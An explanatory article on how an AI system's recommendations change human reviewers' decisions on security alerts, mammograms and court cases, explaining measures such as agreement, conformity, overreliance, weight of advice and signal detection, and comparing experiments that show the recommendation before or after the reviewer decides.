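# How an automated recommendation changes human review of alerts, and which interface designs reduce the effect

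## What does a person reviewing an automated alert do, and how is the influence of advice measured?

Alert review means deciding what to do about cases that an automated system has flagged. For example, fraud software may hold a card payment, a security tool may report odd traffic from a laptop, a classifier may mark a post as likely abuse, or a screening model may score a call to a child-welfare hotline. Most alerts are false alarms. A reviewer looks at the evidence and either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it for further investigation.

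Many of these systems now also propose a decision, called the *recommendation* or advice. The reviewer sees "close" or "escalate" next to the evidence, or a risk score that the team reads as one or the other. Organisations keep a person in the process because the system is sometimes wrong, so the person is useful to the extent that they notice its errors. Researchers have several ways to measure whether reviewers still notice errors after seeing the recommendation. Some of these measures sound alike but count quite different things.

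### From detection to outcome

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks for intrusions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months inside the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts, and reproduces a real alert with the identifying details removed. On 6 July 2026, a sensor detected a machine inside the network contacting an address made of four common words joined by hyphens, under the domain trycloudflare.com. This is the default address format for a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that lets outsiders connect to a machine they could not otherwise reach over the internet. Many tunnels are harmless, but at least one hacking group uses them to control computers it has broken into, so the contact triggered a detection rule, and a case was opened within six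 minutes of the first sighting.

Detection ends at that point and screening begins. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between the upstream rules that generate alerts and the downstream work of filtering, ranking and grouping them and deciding which deserve an analyst's attention. Tier 1 analysts review the alerts first. Tier 2 analysts investigate those that Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats that no rule has detected.

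At the university, the recommendation came from the Companion, an AI agent the researchers had built. Given a ticket, it checked the outside address against reputation services, searched the SOC's logs for the internal machine, looked up which device held that network address at the time, and traced the device to its owner. It then drafted a report with an assessment, a recommended action and (after an early redesign) screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The analyst read the draft, sometimes asked for more, kept or rewrote it, and filed a closing report under their own name. Analysts often settled the tunnel alerts using knowledge that no tool could look up, namely that university students run their own devices and that it is ordinary for a student to set up a tunnel. The Companion rated 40 alerts "uncertain". Analysts closed 26 of those as benign, and 15 of the 26 carried the tunnel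 signature.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) gives the instructions for a language model that issues the final verdict in an automated triage system. A "false positive" verdict closes the alert, possibly with no further human review, while a "true positive" verdict sends it to an analyst. A wrong escalation therefore wastes an analyst's time but will probably be discovered, whereas a wrongly closed alert may never be. The model may not close an alert under these instructions merely because its searches found no supporting signs of an attack.

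Designers can show the recommendation at different points along this path or leave it out. A *recommendation-first* interface shows it with the case or before it. A *decide-first* interface records the reviewer's own decision before showing the recommendation. An *evidence-only* interface gathers and organises evidence, as the Companion did, but makes no recommendation. Some teams add a *blind second review*, in which another person judges the case without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the recommendation.

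### A queue of 1,000 alerts

An invented queue shows why the mistakes are so hard to see from the reviewer's chair. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive and 20 of them are real. The system's recommendations divide them like this:

| | Real cases | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends "escalate" | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| System recommends "close" | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

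Four of the 886 "close" recommendations are wrong (0.45%). A reviewer who accepts every "close" recommendation misses those four cases, which are a fifth of all the real cases in the queue. But a reviewer who checked these recommendations at random would open about 220 alerts for every mistake they found, and after a few days could reasonably conclude that the "close" recommendations are safe.

Both figures are correct. The 0.45% is the share of the system's recommendations to close that are wrong, and the 20% is the share of real cases that it recommends closing. Only the second bears on how many attacks or frauds get through. Ndichu and colleagues put the usual limit for filters in production at under 2% of real threats suppressed, so this invented system would exceed the limit tenfold even though about 99.5% of its recommendations to close are right.

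By comparison, only 16 of the 114 "escalate" recommendations are right, about one in seven, so a reviewer will learn from daily experience that they are usually wrong. Overall accuracy isn't very informative either. The system is right on 898 alerts, or 89.8%, but someone who closed every alert without looking would catch nobody and still be right on 98%.

The arithmetic follows from how rare real cases are, and they can be much rarer in practice than in this queue. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security operations center in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, 1,000 alerts would contain an average of 0.1 real cases.

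### Agreement and conformity

A reviewer whose decisions match the recommendation on 95% of alerts may or may not be following it. Most alerts in the queue are plainly harmless, so the system recommends closing them, and any competent person would close them too. *Agreement* is the share of decisions that match the recommendation. *Conformity* is the change in a reviewer's decision towards the recommendation that is caused by seeing it, whether or not the recommendation is right. Measuring conformity requires knowing what the reviewer would have decided without the advice.

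For an invented reviewer, we can stipulate that. The table shows how many alerts the reviewer escalates in each group when judging the same queue with and without the recommendation on the screen.

| Group of alerts | Number | Escalated without advice | Escalated with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, system recommends "escalate" | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| Real, system recommends "close" | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| False alarm, system recommends "escalate" | 98 | 49 | 69 |
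| False alarm, system recommends "close" | 882 | 49 | 19 |

Without ever seeing the advice, this reviewer matches it on 897 alerts. With it they match on 950. So the agreement rate is 95%, and conformity accounts for 5.3 percentage points of it, or 53 decisions. (This assumes that nobody moves away from the advice, which does happen.)

On balance, the advice helped the reviewer, who caught 16 real cases instead of 15 and escalated 88 false alarms instead of 98. But the reviewer also missed one real case they would have caught alone, because the system recommended closing it. Conformity includes both the gains and the loss, so it needs a separate name from the errors.

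*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes the same distinction in a model of a judge who receives an algorithmic score. The judge's decision matches the recommendation either because the judge would have made that decision anyway or because the judge switches to it. If *q* is the share of cases where the judge would have matched the recommendation anyway and *J* is the chance of switching in the rest, the agreement rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)*J*. For the reviewer above, *q* is 0.897 and *J* is 53/103, or 0.51, so the agreement rate is 95%. If the reviewer's own judgement had matched the system's in only 60% of cases, the same *J* would have produced an agreement rate of 81%.

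The university SOC study shows the limits of using agreement to measure influence. Across 108 tickets, analysts reused at least part of the Companion's text in 98, reached the same verdict in 72 (67%) and kept its recommendation in 74 (69%). But 38 of those 74 were benign findings with no action to remove. Where the Companion's verdict was "uncertain" or "malicious", analysts kept the recommendation in 36 of 70. Banstola and colleagues take the overrides as some reassurance that analysts were not overtrusting the tool. They may be right, but the data cannot settle it, because the analysts chose which tickets to bring to the Companion and read its reasoning before deciding, and the researchers say that it influenced them. Controlled experiments were not feasible in a working SOC, so nobody knows what the same analysts would have concluded unaided.

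### Counting wrong and right reliance

*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* means rejecting a correct one. *Automation bias*, a narrower term than overreliance, means following an automated output, or failing to act because there was none, when the available evidence points the other way. If a reviewer accepts a wrong "close" recommendation on an alert whose evidence looks harmless, they have over-relied, but it would be odd to call this automation bias.

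A single override rate does not separate overreliance from underreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI adviser was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected 28% of the correct advice and accepted 61% of the wrong advice.

Another measure, the *switch rate*, requires reviewers to make a decision before they see the recommendation. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer changes to match the recommendation. It can differ a lot from the agreement rate in the same trials. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from panels of five AI advisers. On one task, the agreement rate was 0.94 and the switch rate 0.65 when the panel was unanimous, compared with 0.61 and 0.28 when it was most divided.

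Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that used such measures and found little consensus on which to use. Twenty of the 22 asked participants to decide before they saw the advice, because most of the finer measures need that first answer. A queue that shows the recommendation first doesn't record a first answer, so the team can calculate agreement from its records but not a switch rate.

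Even the word "overreliance" has competing formulas. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the user first disagreed with the AI, and divides the switches to wrong advice by the number of those cases in which the AI was wrong. Raees and Papangelis divide them by all the cases of first disagreement, whether the AI was wrong or right. And the plain definition counts every wrong recommendation that the reviewer ends up accepting, including those that match what they already thought. Suppose the invented reviewer had recorded the unaided decisions first and then made the same 53 changes. The results would be:

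| Denominator | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong (or all right) recommendations | 72 of 102 = 71% | 20 of 898 = 2% |
| Wrong (or right) recommendations that the reviewer first disagreed with | 21 of 51 = 41% | 20 of 52 = 38% |
| All first disagreements | 21 of 103 = 20% | 20 of 103 = 19% |

The same decisions can produce different overreliance rates depending on which cases are counted in the denominator, so a reader needs to know the denominators before comparing rates from different papers. For example, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets and reports that people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it in only 34% of cases, while people who disagreed with wrong advice rejected it in 80%. These rates suggest that people are stubborn, but they leave out the larger number of cases in which the person and the AI agreed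 from the start and may both have been wrong.

The reviewer's 71% combines following 69 of 98 wrong recommendations to escalate, which wasted time, with following three of four wrong recommendations to close, which let real cases through. The combined rate therefore almost entirely reflects the less serious error. The plain definition of overreliance works best for alert queues as long as "close" and "escalate" recommendations get separate rates.

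### When the advice is a number

Some systems give a risk score, and the reviewer gives one back. Psychologists have long studied this arrangement under the name of the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" makes an estimate, hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice; *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces much of the current work on reliance back to it. The standard measure is

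weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

An analyst who first scores an alert at 30, sees a system score of 80 and settles on 45 has moved 15 of the 50 points towards the system's score, a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the analyst kept their own score, and 1 means that they adopted the system's. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies in this tradition typically report a mean of about 0.3, so people favour their own judgement on average. Seven analysts who ignore the advice and three who copy it would also average 0.3, so the mean doesn't show whether individual analysts combine the two scores.

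A weight above zero is not necessarily a mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which uses the measure on pathologists' estimates, notes that a weight of about 0.5 would generally be rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of the person's initial estimate. The measure is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. It is also unstable when the two are close. For example, if the analyst's initial estimate is 79 and the advice is 80, revising the estimate from 79 to 80 changes the weight from 0 to 1.

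*Stuck on Suggestions* uses weight of advice to measure *anchoring*, the influence of a first value or answer on a later judgement. Reviewers see the system's score first in a recommendation-first interface, but in a decide-first interface their own estimate comes first and may also act as an anchor.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Rates of agreement and reliance describe how a reviewer responds to advice. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for yes-or-no judgements, describes how well the reviewer judges the alerts. The theory assumes that each alert leaves the reviewer with an impression of some strength. Real cases leave stronger impressions on average than false alarms, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer escalates any alert whose impression is stronger than a personal cut-off.

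Two rates are enough to estimate the model. The hit rate is the share of real cases that the reviewer escalates, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false alarms that they escalate. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.1) = −1.28. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

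*Sensitivity*, d', is how well a reviewer tells real cases from false alarms, regardless of how readily they escalate. A d' of zero means they are guessing. The *criterion*, c, is how much evidence they require before calling a case real, and a higher c means they require more. A reviewer who starts escalating more of everything will catch more real cases but also escalate more false alarms. Their c falls, while their d' can stay the same.

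In the invented queue, the system escalates 80% of real cases and 10% of false alarms, so its d' is 2.12 and its c is 0.22. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation has the same d' and c. With advice, the d' of the reviewer in the table rises from 1.96 to 2.18, and c falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) randomly assigned 290 people to different versions of a word puzzle that asked them to judge whether a theme was present. Participants who saw a yes-or-no AI recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower than those who had no AI help, meaning they called a theme present on less evidence. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, so an evaluation that measured only performance would have found no effect.

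An overall criterion can still miss conformity that runs in both directions. For the invented reviewer, c barely moves, from 0.30 to 0.25. But when the queue is split by recommendation, c drops from −0.44 to −1.04 on alerts marked "escalate" and rises from 0.80 to 1.35 on those marked "close". The reviewer now needs much less evidence to escalate the first group and much more to escalate the second, and the two shifts nearly cancel. The estimate for alerts marked "close" would be very imprecise in practice, because it rests on four real cases and one changed decision moves the hit rate by 25 points.

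### The comparison that shows causation

All these measures need a baseline to show influence. To get one, the same cases are judged with and without the advice, which is randomly assigned to cases or reviewers. If the cases differ, the comparison may only reflect that people ask for help with easy alerts, or with hard ones. Random assignment addresses this problem, and a team can do it in its own queue by withholding the recommendation on a random share of alerts. The same person can judge each case twice, as in five of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, or different people can judge it under each condition. Judging twice removes differences between people, but memory of the first judgment can affect the second.

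People can revise an answer just because they look at it again, so a change between their first and final answers is limited evidence that advice influenced them. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing pension portfolios, reports both a measure based on such changes, investors' individual weight on advice, which averaged 0.41, and a causal estimate of 0.368. The causal estimate comes from comparing groups given different recommendations, and it means that the recommendations moved the groups' final portfolios apart by about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. The two figures are close here, but they measure different things and may not be close in other studies.

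*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports preliminary data from what it describes as the first randomised controlled trial of giving judges the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judges' decisions. There were tentative signs that it made them more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it classed as risky, and such opposite effects can produce an average near zero. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) later set out the design more generally. It compares decisions by people without the recommendation, people with it, and the system alone, so one trial can show both whether the advice changes decisions and whether the changes are improvements. In the paper's court data, the score alone misclassified more cases than the judges did, whether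 or not they saw it.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models the possibility that judges become more responsive to an algorithm the more often they encounter it. If alert reviewers, who may see hundreds of recommendations a week, behave the same way, a trial that randomly shows advice on half the alerts will underestimate conformity in a queue that shows it on all of them.

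## Does seeing the recommendation first make reviewers agree with it?

In 1992, Mosier and colleagues had pilots respond to an engine fire in a flight simulator. Some had an automated checklist that recommended the wrong action, and 75% of them followed it. Among pilots who used a paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The experiment made automation bias widely known. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) lists healthcare, the military and process control among the fields where researchers have since documented it.

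Mosier compared pilots who had automated advice with pilots who did not. A team that runs an alert queue often has a narrower choice, between a recommendation-first and a decide-first interface, because its reviewers will eventually see the recommendation either way. To test whether this choice matters, an experiment has to compare the two groups' final decisions, after everyone has seen the same advice. Several striking results in this field do not come from that comparison.

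### Advice compared with no advice

The most alarming figures come from experiments that do not vary when reviewers see the recommendation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with a suggested category on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the results. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because a suggestion was always on the screen, the gap between each pair of figures combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones.

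A July 2026 study in *Radiology* found a similar problem with AI false negatives. The median reader's hit rate fell from 71% to 39% on those cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

*Stuck on Suggestions* separates automation bias from anchoring, though it doesn't vary the order either. In this experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a prediction from a working AI model on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

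The researchers counted automation bias when an expert's correct unaided estimate became wrong after the expert saw a wrong prediction. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the tumour content that direct DNA sequencing requires. Their measure of anchoring did not use this threshold.

Suppose a sample is 30% tumour, and an expert estimates 28% alone and 22% after seeing a prediction of 16%. The expert has moved halfway to the prediction, which is anchoring, and has crossed to the wrong side of the 25% line, which is automation bias. If the sample were 60% tumour and the expert moved from 58% to 52% after seeing a prediction of 46%, the anchoring would be just as strong, but it would not count as automation bias because both estimates are above 25%.

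Automation bias occurred in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review had found in other medical specialties. Those estimates include ones where the AI was right, so when it was wrong, it must have overturned correct estimates more than 7% of the time. The experts also anchored on the AI's prediction, which influenced their final estimate nearly as much as their own earlier one did. Time pressure, which the researchers applied to half the images, increased that influence and made automation-bias errors larger, though no more frequent.

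Some of this would have happened without any AI, since people revise their answers when they look again. The second look also gives the expert new information about the true percentage. Because the AI's prediction contains information about that percentage too, the expert's second estimate would correlate with the prediction even if the expert ignored it. A control group that made both estimates without the AI would have shown how much of this happens anyway.

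### The same advice, earlier or later

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) varied when participants saw the recommendation. Lay participants estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely a defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Some saw an algorithm's risk score before they answered. Others answered, saw the score and answered again, and a third group never saw a score. The scores were sometimes wrong, as they are in real courts. Agudo and colleagues report that the people who answered before seeing the score were the most accurate, but *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) calls the gain marginal. The gain was measured across all defendants, so it doesn't show whether people who answered first were better at resisting wrong scores. They also answered twice, which might have improved their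 accuracy on its own.

Fogliato and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven saw the AI's assessments together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's assessments and could revise. Mars was considering deploying the AI, which matched the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images earlier on 94% of findings. The screen showed the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle next to any finding at 60% or more.

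Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the recommendation-first group and 89% in the decide-first group. The gap is small partly because any given dog lacks most of the 33 findings, and nearly everyone agrees with the AI about the absent ones. When the AI flagged a finding, the recommendation-first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the decide-first group 65%.

The results near the 60% cut-off show the effect of the flag itself more clearly. A finding the AI scores at 58% should look much like one it scores at 62%, but only the second gets a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 20% of the findings just below the cut-off as present and 48% of those just above it. Among radiologists who decided first, the figures were 25% and 40%. In a regression over the full range of AI confidence, the estimated jump at the cut-off was 24 percentage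 points in the recommendation-first group and 11 in the decide-first group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Of the experiments here, this one gives the clearest evidence that order changes how much a recommendation influences people.

Whether the extra influence did harm depended on whether the AI was right. Fogliato and colleagues split the results this way for the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the answer key is most reliable. When the AI was right, the recommendation-first group agreed with it on 96% of these findings and the decide-first group on 94%. When it was wrong, the recommendation-first group agreed with it on 38% and the decide-first group on 34%. The standard errors on the wrong-advice figures are 2 and 4 points, so the four-point difference could easily be noise. Even if the difference is real, it would not have reduced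 overall accuracy much. An AI that is right 94% of the time gives right advice about 16 times as often as wrong advice, so a two-point gain when it is right outweighs a four-point loss when it is wrong, provided that all mistakes are equally serious.

The radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's advice then changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those on which they had initially disagreed with it. Their final diagnoses must therefore be close to what they would have produced without the AI. This means that comparing the two orders was nearly the same as comparing advice with no advice, yet overall agreement differed by only two points.

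Order also seemed to matter less for urgent findings. Of the flagged findings that needed immediate care, the two groups marked 67% and 65% as present, compared with 76% and 65% of the less urgent ones. Perhaps the radiologists looked more carefully when an animal's life might depend on it. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results, so it needs a separate test.

### What happens to a correct first judgement

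Agudo and colleagues modelled their two experiments on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see its risk rating first, then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it.

In the first experiment, 150 lay people in Spain judged three criminal cases. Each came with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, and a simulated AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. The AI was right on the first two cases and wrong on the last, where its rating contradicted the witnesses. Participants in the recommendation-first group confirmed or modified the AI's rating, and then gave their own judgement of high, medium or low. Those in the decide-first group did the same two steps in reverse. The results for the last case were:

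| When the AI was wrong | Recommendation-first (76 people) | Decide-first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in their own judgement, with no AI rating on the screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Chose the AI's wrong rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |

In the top row, the decide-first group had not yet seen the AI's rating of the case, while the recommendation-first group had. The 29-point gap therefore measures the harm from seeing wrong advice compared with seeing none, like the gap in the simulated engine fire. Once the decide-first group saw the wrong rating, the share with the correct answer fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, and the remaining nine-point advantage over the other group was not statistically significant. The gap is smaller still between the last answers each group gave on the case, with 43.2% of the decide-first group and 36.8%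 of the recommendation-first group correct.

Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the wrong rating. Another 67 chose "medium", so the main effect of wrong advice was to make people unsure. A reviewer who has to close or escalate an alert has no middle option, and we can't tell from the experiment which of the two these 67 people would have chosen.

Seeing a correct AI rating improved reviewers' accuracy about as much as seeing a wrong one reduced it. In the recommendation-first group, 63.2% judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of the decide-first group, who judged them before seeing the rating.

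In the second experiment, 260 Spanish-speaking participants rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a 0-to-100 scale. The AI was wrong on three of the nine. The researchers removed the more ambiguous witness statements so that the right verdict was obvious in every case, but wrong advice still shifted judgements towards the AI's rating. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not seen the AI's wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, and people who had seen it put it at 28.2. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 without the wrong rating and 70.8 with it. Right advice moved the averages by only 2.0 and 3.5 points, and neither change was significant on its own.

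Agudo and colleagues take this to suggest that right advice helps less than it may seem, whereas wrong advice does serious harm. But right advice also had less room to change people's ratings. If we treat "low" as 0 and "high" as 100, someone who already puts guilt at 18.9 can move at most 18.9 points towards "low". As a share of the available distance, wrong advice moved people by 11% to 12% and right advice by 11% to 16%. On this calculation, participants gave right and wrong advice about the same weight, even though they could have checked it against the witness statements.

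Order made no detectable difference once everyone had seen the rating. In the recommendation-first group, 24.2% adopted a wrong rating at least once, compared with 21.1% in the decide-first group. On the three cases with wrong advice, 29.5% of the recommendation-first group and 31.3% of the decide-first group answered correctly every time.

### Wrong advice to breast radiologists

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), report an experiment in which advice did about as much damage when it came second as when it came first. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with an AI's suggested category, and with the category plus a heatmap of the areas the AI had focused on. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category, making them wrong but still plausible, according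 to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*.

In each AI phase, six radiologists each read 60 altered mammograms, for a total of 360 readings. In half of these, the AI's category appeared before the radiologist decided, and the radiologist followed the altered category in 65 of 180 (36.1%). In the other half, the radiologist gave a first reading before the category appeared, then wrongly revised that reading in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

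The two percentages are close but measure different things. The 33.9% covers only correct first readings that became wrong, so it excludes cases where the radiologist's first reading already matched the altered category, even though the final decision was equally wrong. The 36.1% was measured without a first reading, so it seems to include cases where the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category without any help.

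Suppose that 5% of unaided readings would have matched the altered category. The advice would then have caused errors in about 31% of AI-first cases and 34% of AI-second cases, and about 36% of AI-first cases and 39% of AI-second cases would have ended in the wrong category. Deciding before seeing the advice would therefore look slightly worse on both measures. The 5% is invented, but the true figure is unlikely to be zero, so the published rates are weak evidence that deciding first protects reviewers from wrong advice.

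In the AI-second errors, the radiologists gave up their own correct readings after seeing the AI's advice. "Conformity" is a better description of this than the researchers' confusing term, "anchoring-related revision bias", because radiologists who anchored on their first readings would have kept them.

Adding the heatmaps reduced wrong agreement in both orders, to 32 of 180 (17.8%) when the AI came first and 31 of 180 (17.2%) when it came second. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated odds ratios of 0.56 and 0.61, a smaller improvement than the roughly 0.38 and 0.41 implied by the raw counts. The heatmap phase was the last of three, so the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. Practice or memory could account for part of the improvement, even though the readings were at least a month apart.

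Without heatmaps, the least experienced radiologists followed altered AI-first advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had two people, so the difference is seven decisions. AuntMinnieEurope notes that half of the mammograms showed cancer and that a 30% error rate is far above that of a system in clinical use. The researchers therefore present their figures as a demonstration that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, not as an estimate of how often it does.

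### How large is the effect of order?

The experiments by Fogliato, Agudo, Pesapane and their colleagues allow a rough comparison of how often people followed wrong advice when they saw it before making their own judgment and when they saw it after.

| Experiment | What the figure counts | Recommendation-first | Decide-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Wrong AI assessments accepted | 38% | 34% |
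| Agudo and colleagues, experiment 1 | People who chose the AI's wrong rating | 20% | 14% |
| Agudo and colleagues, experiment 2 | People who chose a wrong AI rating at least once | 24% | 21% |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Altered advice followed, or a correct reading wrongly revised | 36% | 34% |

In every row, reviewers agreed with wrong advice more often when they saw it first, by two to six points. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance, and the last row compares two different measures. The most natural reading is that order has a small effect on final decisions, but the results would also fit no effect. Whether reviewers see wrong advice at all matters much more than the order. Seeing it lowered accuracy by 29 points in Agudo's first experiment.

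Other studies with lay participants had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals, in which people who answered before seeing the advice relied less on wrong advice. Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own that found no anchoring and no difference in performance between the two orders.

The order does change what a team has on record, because only an interface that asks reviewers to decide first keeps their unaided judgements. When the AI was wrong in Agudo's first experiment, reviewers' unaided judgements were right considerably more often than the decisions that replaced them. Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest that the AI should give a second opinion and a third party should examine any disagreement.

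People's willingness to revise also varied widely between experiments. The veterinary radiologists changed about 5% of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI. In Agudo's first experiment, the number of decide-first participants with the right answer dropped from 49 to 32 after they saw the wrong rating, a net loss of 35%. Expertise doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the breast radiologists were specialists too and wrongly revised about a third of the time. The tasks may explain more of it, since a veterinary radiologist had to go back through a list of 33 findings to revise anything, whereas a breast radiologist could accept the AI's suggestion by moving one category.

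It is hard to say how much the lay samples limit the conclusions, because no experiment here gave lay people and professionals the same task in both orders (recommendation first and judgment first). Agudo and colleagues defend their use of lay participants by citing earlier work in which lay people and professionals behaved alike, while Fogliato and colleagues argue that experts have ingrained routines and may handle advice differently.

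Simulated advice is probably the more serious limitation for alert review. Agudo's AI was wrong in a third of the cases, and in those cases it contradicted all the witnesses. The altered mammogram ratings were wrong almost as often. In the invented queue of 1,000 alerts, only 0.45% of the "close" recommendations were wrong, and an alert that a system wrongly recommends closing will often look harmless to a person too. Reviewers therefore have less reason to doubt the advice and less chance of noticing when it is wrong, so they may accept wrong "close" recommendations more often than participants accepted wrong advice in these experiments. It is harder to guess whether seeing the recommendation first would also have a larger effect, because a reviewer who finds the alert harmless will already want to close it before seeing any recommendation.

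## Why does a recommendation change a reviewer's judgement?

Suppose an analyst is about to escalate an alert, sees that the system recommends closing it, and closes it instead. There are at least five possible reasons. The analyst may reasonably have treated the recommendation as evidence. The recommendation may have anchored the analyst's judgement, as even a random number can. Agreeing may have been less work than disagreeing. Working with the system may have changed how much evidence the analyst requires before escalating any alert. Or the analyst may still believe that the alert is real but not want to be on record disagreeing with the system.

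The reason matters because it affects which remedy could work. Hiding the advice from analysts who learn from it would throw away information, while analysts who agree to save work may only need an easier way to disagree. Several reasons can operate at once, but each predicts something that the others do not:

| Explanation | Observation that would separate it from the rest |
|---|---|
| Reasonable updating | Reviewers follow a source more closely the more accurate they know it to be, and ignore it when they know it is uninformative |
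| Anchoring | Reviewers still move towards advice that they know is uninformative |
| Saving effort | Conformity changes when disagreeing takes more or less work, although the advice is the same |
| Shifted criterion | Reviewers escalate more (or less) of everything, including alerts that arrive without a recommendation, and their d' stays the same |
| Personal cost | Reviewers conform more in decisions recorded under their name than in private judgements of the same alerts |

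### When following the advice is correct

The system in the invented queue recommends closing 20% of real cases and 90% of false alarms. A "close" recommendation is therefore 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, times as likely for a real case as for a false alarm. Under Bayes' rule, a reviewer who sees this recommendation should multiply their odds that the alert is real by 0.22.

Suppose a reviewer has examined an alert and puts the chance that it is real at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The team considers a missed case 19 times as costly as a wasted escalation, so it wants reviewers to escalate anything with more than a 5% chance of being real. On their own evidence, this reviewer should escalate. Then they see that the system recommends closing the alert:

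new odds = (1/9) × (0.2/0.9) = 0.025, or a probability of 2.4%.

The chance that the alert is real is now below 5%, so the reviewer should close it. Among 1,000 alerts like this one, about 24 would be real, and a reviewer who followed the advice would miss them all. Those misses would do as much harm as 458 wasted escalations, but escalating all 1,000 alerts would waste 976. An auditor would count the 24 misses as overreliance, but following a recommendation is not an error in itself, and here it was the best decision each time with the information available.

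A reviewer who updates this way should also sometimes reject the advice. If the evidence had put the chance at 30%, the recommendation would have lowered it only to 9%, and the reviewer should still have escalated. With these numbers, a reviewer should follow a "close" recommendation only if their own estimate before seeing it is below about 19%.

The calculation assumes that the system's mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. If the same harmless-looking detail in the same logs misled both of them, the recommendation adds little new evidence. In the extreme case it adds none, so the chance should stay at 10%, and a reviewer who lowers it to 2.4% has counted the same evidence twice. This could easily happen in an alert queue, where the reviewer and the system often look at much the same data.

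Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues that researchers have mistaken updating on advice for bias. He re-examines a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told workers that the AI was 85% accurate, but in the main task of the second of their two experiments it was right only about 60% of the time. When it was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than those who didn't, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring. Collins points out that the workers had good reason to trust the AI, given its stated accuracy, and that when it was right they did much better than the unaided group. Conditions that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

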